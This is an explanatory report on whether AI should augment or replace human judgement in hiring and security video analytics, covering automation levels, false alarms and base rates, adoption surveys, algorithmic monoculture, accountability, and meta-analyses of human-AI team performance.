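# Augmenting or replacing human judgement in hiring and security video analytics

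## How hiring and video security decisions are made, and what AI can take over

Employers and security teams both pick a few people or events out of many. An employer looks for one person to hire among hundreds of applicants, and a security team looks for an intruder, a weapon or a wanted person in footage from dozens of cameras. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work by ranking CVs, scoring recorded interviews, flagging movement near a fence at night and comparing the faces of passers-by with police photographs. A person usually stays involved, but how much that helps depends on which part of the decision they still make.

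Mistakes in hiring and video security harm individuals. When software wrongly screens out an applicant, that person loses a chance at a livelihood and may never learn why. A false alarm from a camera can bring armed police. In 2025, officers held a student at gunpoint outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after a detection system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. A wrong face match can lead police to jail an innocent person. Missed threats also do harm, since someone can carry an unnoticed weapon into a building.

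### Hiring, step by step

Hiring starts with finding candidates. The employer writes down what the job requires, advertises it, and may have recruiters search for people who have not applied. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes this step at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters used to search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by keyword, job title and filters such as education or salary. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of candidates suggested by software, which compares the text of the job advertisement with the text of each CV, predicts how well they match, and lists the highest-scoring people. Recruiters can work through the list or skip it, and can still search the database themselves. For an average vacancy, they view about 106 CVs and contact about 23 people.

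Screening comes next. Software extracts jobs, dates and qualifications from each application (recruiters call this parsing), filters out applicants who don't meet the requirements, and ranks the rest. Applicants who are filtered out are no longer considered, while those ranked low may still be seen if the recruiter reads far enough down the list. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review built around 40 works on recruitment AI, describes two ways a filter can go wrong. It can treat an employer's preference as a strict requirement, or it can count missing information against the applicant. For example, an applicant may have a work permit but not mention it on their CV.

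AI schedules interviews. Some employers also use it to score recorded video answers, and others have it conduct the first interview. A hiring manager usually makes the final choice. Among the 40 works they reviewed, Zhao and Wei found none that shows AI can safely make that choice alone.

Most applicants are rejected, but rejection seldom gets attention as a separate step. A recruiter may reject an application after reading it, a filter may remove it before anyone reads it, or it may rank too low for anyone to open. The applicant can receive the same email in all three cases.

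For this reason, "automated" describes a step, not a whole process. Suppose 500 people apply, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and picks one. The recruiter can disagree with the software about any of those 20, but the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 480. Zhao and Wei stress that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover, and here the recruiter never sees a qualified candidate whom the software ranked too low. Jobindex's recruiters are better placed because they can search the database for people the list left out.

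### Video security, step by step

A video security process runs from detection through an alert to verification, identification if it matters who the person is, and a response. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians* illustrates most of these steps with an invented case. (Security Management is the magazine of ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and one of the article's two authors works for the security company Allied Universal.) At 3:42 a.m. software flags somebody who keeps approaching a side entrance and retreating in the rain, and alerts the security operations centre, where staff watch the site. An analyst looks at the video, checks the access logs and sees that the person is not trying to get in and may only want shelter. But it is the third such incident in ten days, and the next morning a manager arranges better lighting and has a camera moved.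 In this case AI handled the detection and the alert, people handled the verification and the response, and nobody needed to identify the visitor.

In live facial recognition, identification comes first. Police compile a watchlist of face images, and the system compares passers-by against it. According to Statewatch (2026), a civil liberties group, the images generally come from custody photographs, and the system has to scan every face in the area to find the people on the list. An alert is therefore a proposed identification, and the officer who receives it must judge whether the match is right and whether to stop the person.

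Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that cameras in Manchester city centre registered 34,400 faces in under four and a half hours on 29 December 2025. The software compared them with a watchlist of 8,684 entries and produced 11 alerts, which led to three arrests and seven other outcomes. Officers decided whether to make each arrest, but the software alone screened out the other 34,389 faces, and no officer could have checked that result.

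AI also helps after an incident. At ISC West, a security trade show in March 2026, ASIS International found many products that let investigators search footage by describing what they are looking for in plain language, along with tools for managing evidence and generating reports.

### Degrees of automation

In *augmentation*, AI informs a person or does part of the work, and a person makes the decision. In *full automation*, the AI's output takes effect without a person judging the case. In *selective automation*, AI settles some cases alone and hands the rest to a person. Jobindex's list of suggestions is augmentation. The Manchester operation is selective automation, and so is the arrangement in which a recruiter reads 20 of 500 applications, even though the employer could truthfully say that a person chose whom to hire.

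Engineers often classify the same designs by the person's role. In the scheme that Kaya and Bogers adopt, a person *in the loop* takes part in every decision the system makes, and they place Jobindex's recruiters in this group. A person *on the loop* supervises the system and steps in only when needed. A person *out of the loop* has no part in the operation, which can make sense where humans lack the expertise or the reaction time, as with collision detection. On-the-loop supervision is easy to overrate. If doors lock automatically and an operator can release them but does not review each locking, every locking the operator leaves in place is a fully automated decision.

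None of these labels shows whether the person can change the result. *Human oversight* means a person's power and practical ability to understand, correct, override or stop an automated decision. The *reviewer* is the person who checks an AI's recommendation or alert before it takes effect. A reviewer with three seconds to decide and no access to the original video has little oversight, whatever their formal role.

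*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a finer division, into four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each can be automated to any degree, independently of the others. In hiring, software may collect and score CVs and later send the invitations, leaving a recruiter only the decision about whom to invite. On a Manchester street, the cameras gather images, the software analyses them, and officers decide what to do and act, at least when a face triggers an alert.

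Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A guard who once watched a wall of screens now judges a queue of alerts, which calls for different skills.

Zhao and Wei grade recruiting systems on five levels, from lowest to highest: rewriting or extracting text, recommending candidates, assembling evidence for a person, searching adaptively, and contacting people or changing records. They record separately how much authority the employer has granted, because a system may message candidates, or even interview them, while a person still makes the final decision.

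### False alarms, misses, thresholds and base rates

Most of these systems produce a score, such as how closely a face resembles a photograph or how well a CV fits a job. The *threshold* is the score above which the system flags, recommends or rejects. A *false alarm* is a flag for something that is not there, and a *miss* is a failure to flag something that is. Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

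How many alerts are correct also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. Suppose a camera system looks for guns among 100,000 people entering a building, ten of whom carry one. It detects nine guns in ten and wrongly flags one unarmed person in a thousand.

| | Carrying a gun | Not carrying a gun | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 100 (false alarms) | 109 |
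| No alert | 1 (miss) | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| All | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of unarmed people, but only 9 of its 109 alerts, about one in twelve, are for a real gun. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were armed, the same software at the same threshold would produce 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about nine in ten alerts would be correct.

Wanted faces are rare in a crowd too. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 faces, according to Guardian figures repeated by Statewatch. A system can still be useful when wanted faces are this rare if its false alarms are rarer still. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. That rate is a share of everyone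 who walked past, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. The Manchester register shows this more directly, listing 42 alerts, none of them false, from five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026.

The register has no column for misses. If a wanted person walked past and the software raised no alert, nobody would know. Hiring has the same gap, probably a worse one. A false alarm in hiring is a recommended applicant who cannot do the job, which the employer is likely to discover at the interview or in the first months. A miss is a capable applicant whom the software left off the list and who goes to work somewhere else. Jobindex does not even learn whether the people its recruiters contact get the job. The threshold in hiring is also not always a fixed score. When a recruiter reads the top 20, the cut-off rises with the number of applicants,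 so the same person can make the list in a quiet month and miss it in a busy one.

### How widely employers and security teams use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, has the broadest recent figures for the United States. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

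For hiring, SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said their human resources department used AI, and 27% said it was used in recruiting, more than in any other area. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Most of the use was for routine tasks such as parsing CVs and scheduling interviews. Of all respondents, 56% said their organisation did not formally measure whether its AI investments succeeded.

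Figures for security are weaker, because vendors sponsor the main surveys, which draw respondents from people connected to a professional association. In ASIS International's *Understanding the Evolving Role of Security* (2025), sponsored by the software company Resolver, 57% of security professionals said their organisation used AI in security in some way, which includes drafting messages with a chatbot. Some 26% had added face recognition or other advanced biometrics to access control, and 23% had added object detection or motion tracking to their cameras. About 445 people, mostly the association's members and customers, answered these questions in late 2024, according to Security Management's *Corporate Security Is Curious about AI, But Is It Useful Yet?* (2025). ASIS International's *Excelling at Security Controls and Visibility* (2026), which had a different sponsor, reports that 29%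 of organisations used face or iris recognition for access control, up from 14% in 2023.

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in London through live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In private security, people still do much of the watching. In the 2026 ASIS survey, 78% of organisations use actively monitored video to detect access breaches. In the earlier survey, only 17% of those using AI said it had let them cut security staff.

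## The case for keeping human judgement, and the case against

The idea that computers should strengthen human thinking and leave decisions to people dates from the early 1960s, according to Tong (2026) in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. J.C.R. Licklider wanted computers to do routine work while people set goals and evaluated results, and Douglas Engelbart wanted tools that would make people better at solving complex problems.

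Today's case for augmentation combines six claims. Evidence can support or undermine four of them:

- People know things the system does not.
- People and machines make different errors, so together they make fewer.
- A system that many employers share repeats the same mistake everywhere.
- Augmenting workers spreads economic gains more widely than replacing them.

The other two rest on values:

- Someone must answer for a decision and hear an appeal.
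- A person is owed judgement by a person.

An employer or security team can accept some of these and reject others, and they do not all call for the same design.

Companies that sell AI often argue for augmentation. In *Human oversight in the age of AI security*, Kazerani writes that AI "augments human capabilities – not replaces them". He is a senior vice president at Motorola Solutions, which sells security cameras and video analytics software. Patel and Weinbaum make a similar case about cybersecurity in *When machines judge without knowing*. Weinbaum is a lawyer at UKG, which sells human resources software. The argument suits vendors because it reassures the staff who will use the product and leaves the customer's employee responsible for the final decision. The argument may still be right, but a buyer should want independent evidence.

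### What people know that the system does not

Patel and Weinbaum argue that human judgement depends on context. An analyst knows how much risk the organisation tolerates, can question whether a pattern means anything, and can decide not to act. In Kazerani's example, a camera flags a gathering in a restricted area, and an operator who looks at the live video may see that it is a harmless group of employees. In hiring, a recruiter may know that a team is about to lose its only German speaker, a fact the job advertisement does not mention.

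Part of this advantage comes only from access to information. Software that could read the staff rota might also recognise the gathering as harmless, and the employer could add German to the advertisement. The advantage shrinks as organisations connect their systems to more records. People keep the advantage where nobody has recorded the information, or where someone has to go and find out, such as by phoning a referee or walking to the door.

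More information does not guarantee a better decision, though. The person also has to combine it with everything else, and decades of research suggest that people do this badly.

### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people. In "clinical" prediction an expert weighs the information in their head, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction a rule combines it the same way every time. The few studies available then favoured the rule. By 1996 there were 136 studies from many fields, and the experts' informal judgement had done better in no more than 5% of them, according to Meehl's preface of that year, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

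Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, asked the same question about hiring and university admissions. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcome from as nearly as possible the same information. The experts had all the information the formula had, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

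| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance was more than 50% higher than the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection process by letting experts combine the data. Neither method predicts job performance well. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19% of the variation and the experts for about 8%.

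Inconsistency explains much of the gap. An expert may give great weight to past achievements for one candidate and little for the next. Researchers can estimate the weights an expert uses on average and apply them to every candidate. This simple model of the expert usually predicts better than the expert does. If the expert's departures from the average reflected real insight, the model would predict worse than the expert. Studies that looked for insight beyond what a formula captures usually found little or none.

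A common objection to formulas is that jobs change, and an expert can adapt when a formula cannot. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have stayed stable for decades, and that formulas still predict well when their weights are somewhat wrong. If a job did change suddenly, the employer could ask experts for new weights for the formula. A small employer without enough data to calculate weights could do the same, or take them from published research.

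The evidence is limited to studies from 1943 to 2003, and most of the formulas combined inputs such as test scores, interview ratings and the results of simulated work exercises. With the strictest correction for chance, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the outcomes, though it did not reverse. The results undermine the practice of letting a recruiter adjust a sound score by instinct, but they do not show that a language model reading CVs predicts better than a recruiter.

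Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people gather information well but combine it poorly, so a recruiter could conduct the interview and rate each answer, and a formula could add up the ratings. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners seldom use formulas to combine information, even though this matches or outperforms holistic judgement in selecting staff and students. In security, an operator who checks the access logs after an alert is gathering new information, so these findings are weaker evidence against human judgement there.

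People also discriminate. The economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names, and some companies discriminated much more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) contrasts the 2.1-point gap with bias in language models.

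Replacing people with software does not remove bias. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games and tried to remove bias from each of its models. In about 11% of the positions with enough data, the system recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group, and the difference was statistically significant. One advantage of software is that an auditor can run the same applicants through it again and an engineer can then change it.

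### Whether people and machines make different errors

Two imperfect judges can do better than one if they fail on different cases. Suppose software misses 10% of guns and a guard watching the same video misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated and either can raise the alarm, only 2% of guns get past both. If the guard misses every gun the software misses, because both tend to miss guns half hidden by a coat, 10% still get past. False alarms also add up, since either can raise one.

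Most security teams instead show the guard only what the software flags. The guard can then dismiss false alarms but cannot catch anything the software missed. If the software flags 90% of guns and the guard correctly confirms 80% of those, the pair detects 72%, which is less than either would detect alone. Human review makes misses more common, though it may still be worthwhile for the false alarms it prevents.

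The person's errors must also stay different from the AI's after the person has seen its answer. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 participants went along with a racially biased AI's preferences about 90% of the time. According to Tong's summary, meta-analyses of human-AI performance tend to find that people and AI together make worse decisions than AI alone.

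A second AI model may cost less than a human reviewer, but its opinion may not be independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The study did not measure how much human errors overlap with those of models.

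### When many employers use the same system

Shared errors matter more when a whole labour market depends on one system, a situation known as *algorithmic monoculture*. An applicant whom the system undervalues could be rejected everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that employers as a group can also end up with worse hires, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own recruiter.

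In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first hire. Its own recruiter would instead rank the remaining candidates independently.

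In a small example of how this can go wrong, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard way of adding random error to a ranking. Each extra pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability for a recruiter and multiplies it by 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

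| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each gets 2.236, less than the 2.241 each would get if both used their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions on the rankings, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though both would do better with their own recruiters.

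The theorem does not imply a large loss, and in this example the loss is about 0.25%. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 64% of the time, both firms would do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related model. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms consider one another's choices, for example to avoid all interviewing the same people.

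The worry about individual applicants has some support in real data. Bommasani and colleagues examined 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. When the researchers analysed Kline's 108 companies, which did not share a screening system, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of job, so the shared vendor may not explain all of the difference in results.

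The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of applicants for jobs they had not applied for. All of them would have passed the screen for at least one job. But an applicant would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Language models may increase the overlap. Bone and colleagues had ten models choose between pairs of invented candidates, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of this was agreement on merit, because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs. It also made them less likely to pick older applicants, a bias that appeared in eight of the ten models.

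Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of the criticism, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They point out that if three people compete for two jobs, one will go without, whether or not the employers share a ranking. A shared algorithm changes who misses out, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude a particular race or gender more often than a mixture of algorithms would. They take the loss of independent information more seriously. An employer could recover some of it by combining several algorithms into one score, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical.

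Their argument about jobs does not contradict the pymetrics finding, which concerns who gets past screening, but it does mean that a high rate of shared rejection is not by itself evidence of more unemployment. The worry about monoculture is a reason to want variety, and human judgement is only one way to provide it. A recruiter adds little by reading the top 20 names on a shared ranking, and more by independently searching the other applications. A genuinely different algorithm would also add more, but correlated errors make such algorithms hard to find.

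### Who gains when AI replaces or assists workers

The economic argument concerns the people who do the work, such as recruiters and guards. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when AI helps people do new things, they remain indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. When AI copies what they already do, they lose bargaining power, and wealth and influence pass to whoever controls the technology. He thinks businesses automate too much because replacing a task is simpler than redesigning the work, and businesses do not bear the wider social costs of lost jobs.

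In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and reduced the drivers' wages, but they also let millions of other people drive for a living. In the economists' model, a job combines a task that needs a rare skill with one that anybody can do. If AI takes over the skilled task and many less skilled workers are available, total wages can rise and inequality can fall. If everyone already has the skill, wages can fall. By the same logic, software that ranks CVs might weaken a specialist recruiter's position but let a small shop owner hire without a recruiter.

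*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since provided some evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which analysed US payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to substitute for their own tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they used it as a complement.

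This fits Brynjolfsson's argument, but he and his co-authors stress that the figures do not show that AI caused the falls. The gap narrows when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The figures also cover whole occupations, so they cannot show what happens when one employer keeps its recruiters involved in hiring decisions. A recruiter who now only approves a machine's choices may keep the job but lose much of the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wants to protect.

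### Who answers for the decision

A rejected applicant, or someone the police have stopped, needs somebody who can explain and correct the decision. Patel and Weinbaum warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when an organisation automates decisions without settling who is accountable. Putting a person in charge of each decision seems the natural remedy.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, shows how that can fail. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

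One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. Because of a misleading reading, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks, but news reports concentrated on "human error". Elish makes a similar point about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

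Employers can easily create the same problem in an office. A recruiter who must approve 300 automated rejections an hour has 12 seconds for each. If one proves discriminatory, the recruiter will be on record as having approved it, although the employer chose the software and set the pace.

Accountability therefore depends on someone having the power and time to change the result, which does not always require a person in every decision. An employer could fully automate an early screening step, make a named manager answerable for its error rate, and let applicants appeal to someone who can reopen the case. That might serve applicants better than a rushed human approval with no appeal. But the student whom police held at gunpoint after a camera alert about a bag of crisps could not have appealed in time, so somebody has to judge such an alert before armed officers act on it.

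### Being judged by a person

The last claim is that people deserve human judgement when a decision affects their livelihood or liberty, even if it makes no difference to the result. On this view, it is disrespectful to reject or detain someone without a person considering them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Hedden and Raghavan discuss, comes close to this when she argues that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. She leaves open whether human consideration is good in itself.

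Hedden and Raghavan disagree with her about chances, arguing that an applicant had a chance before the software screened them out, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that getting through to a human can give an applicant confidence or interview practice, but they see little or no benefit if the applicant never hears about it and does not get the job. A supporter of human judgement could answer that respect does not depend on the applicant finding out. Data cannot settle that disagreement. It does show that human consideration can be hasty or prejudiced, and a glance at a CV hardly meets the standard the claim implies.

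Both value claims can hold even where AI is more accurate. Suppose a face-matching system would cause 2 wrongful stops in every 100, and officers deciding alone would cause 5. Accuracy would then be no reason to let officers choose whom to stop. But the two people wrongly stopped would still need someone to hear their explanation and let them go, and the other 98 might still be owed an explanation from a person. Leaving the whole decision to officers would cause three more wrongful stops in every 100. The police could avoid much of that increase by using the software to select whom to approach and requiring an officer to explain the stop, listen, and release anyone who is plainly not the person on the watchlist.

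## What experiments show about people and AI deciding together

To find out whether a reviewer improves an AI's decisions, an organisation needs to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Researchers call these the three arms of a test, and all three must use the same kind of cases and the same measure of success.

The three arms allow two comparisons. *Gain over the human alone* is how much better a person performs with AI than without it. *Synergy* is harder to achieve, because the person and the AI together must outperform whichever of them does better alone. Suppose recruiters judge 60% of applicants correctly on their own and 70% with advice from software. That is a gain of 10 points. But if the software alone would judge 80% correctly, involving the recruiters lowers accuracy by 10 points. A test that only compared recruiters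 with and without the software would not show this loss.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 physicians, some with a language model and some without, and also tested the model alone. Physicians who could consult the model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so a hospital that compared only the two groups of physicians might wrongly conclude that the model was poor at diagnostic reasoning.

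If the law requires a person to decide, or an employer wants one for other reasons, using the AI alone is not an option. The gain over the human alone is then a more useful figure than synergy. The AI-only arm still shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by having a person decide.

### The average result

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It is a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version pools 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. It reports each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

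People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of -0.35 (-0.52 to -0.18). The second figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, because only about one experiment in eight had measured the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the most unusual experiments, the loss shrank to -0.20. The gain over the human alone may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

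*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Combinations outperformed the human alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.23. Hardly any studies appear in both analyses, so the arrival of generative AI does not seem to have changed the basic result. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

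The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both | Gain over the human alone | Compared with the better of the two |
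|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | -4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

When a person has the final say, they can correct the AI's errors or overrule its right answers. The pair beats the AI only if the corrections outnumber the mistaken overrulings. The AI misjudged 27 of 100 hotel reviews, and people overruled four more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. With the birds, they corrected 17 more wrong answers than they overruled right ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) develop this accounting into formal conditions for synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* These conditions depend on whether each side corrects the other's errors.

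Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People spotting fake reviews did little better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Hiring and security decisions mostly resemble tasks that involve choosing among fixed options. On such tasks in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better (g = +0.19), though the true effect could be zero.

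In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each judged the whole case, and the person then chose an answer. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that instead gave each a different part of the task had better results on both measures. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and they averaged 0.22, with an interval from -0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 finding is also tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed in other ways. It does fit the older finding from personnel selection that people gather information well but combine it poorly.

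### Explanations and feedback

There is only weak evidence that people catch more AI errors when the AI gives reasons for its answers, though many designers expect this. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 one found that they were associated with a larger gain over the human alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made a more direct comparison by pooling studies in which 7,706 participants received AI advice either with or without an explanation, and found that the explanations added little. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

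*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that most experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. It re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which means showing participants the correct answer after each case.

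The table shows their estimates of synergy, where a positive number means that people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Type of experiment | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | -0.17 | -0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | -0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 |

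Explanations went with synergy only where people also received feedback, and even there the interval includes zero. Explanations without feedback went with a loss, the only estimate that clearly differs from zero. Among studies with explanations, results were an estimated 0.60 higher in those with feedback, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the 10 studies with feedback could explain their better results.

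The idea is still plausible, because an explanation gives a person something to check and feedback teaches them which explanations to believe. But Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. A guard who walks to the fence after an alert learns within minutes whether anyone was there, while a recruiter may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is any good.

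### Conversation and one-way advice

In many experiments, the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed an experiment in which people could question the AI and ask it to try again. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then, with different questions, while chatting with one of two language models. Working alone, participants got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71% right by itself, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model, got 39%.

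After adjusting for question difficulty, people improved by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call this improvement synergy when it comes from the person and the AI working together. The results also pass a different test, which is whether people with AI outscore both people alone and the AI alone. People with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama outscored people alone, who had outscored Llama alone.

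People also improved on questions that the AI, working by itself, answered correctly no more than half the time. This suggests that they were doing more than copying its answers, although the AI may have given them the right answer in some conversations.

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people received advice from an AI but could not reply to it. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation. The last two columns show how much better or worse people did with the advice than without it.

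| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | -10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | -13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | -14.2 points |

On average, people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone in all three tasks, although the result for logic might not hold with different questions. But on each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it, so the whole benefit came from following the AI when it was right. Automation bias would produce this pattern, which an average score doesn't show.

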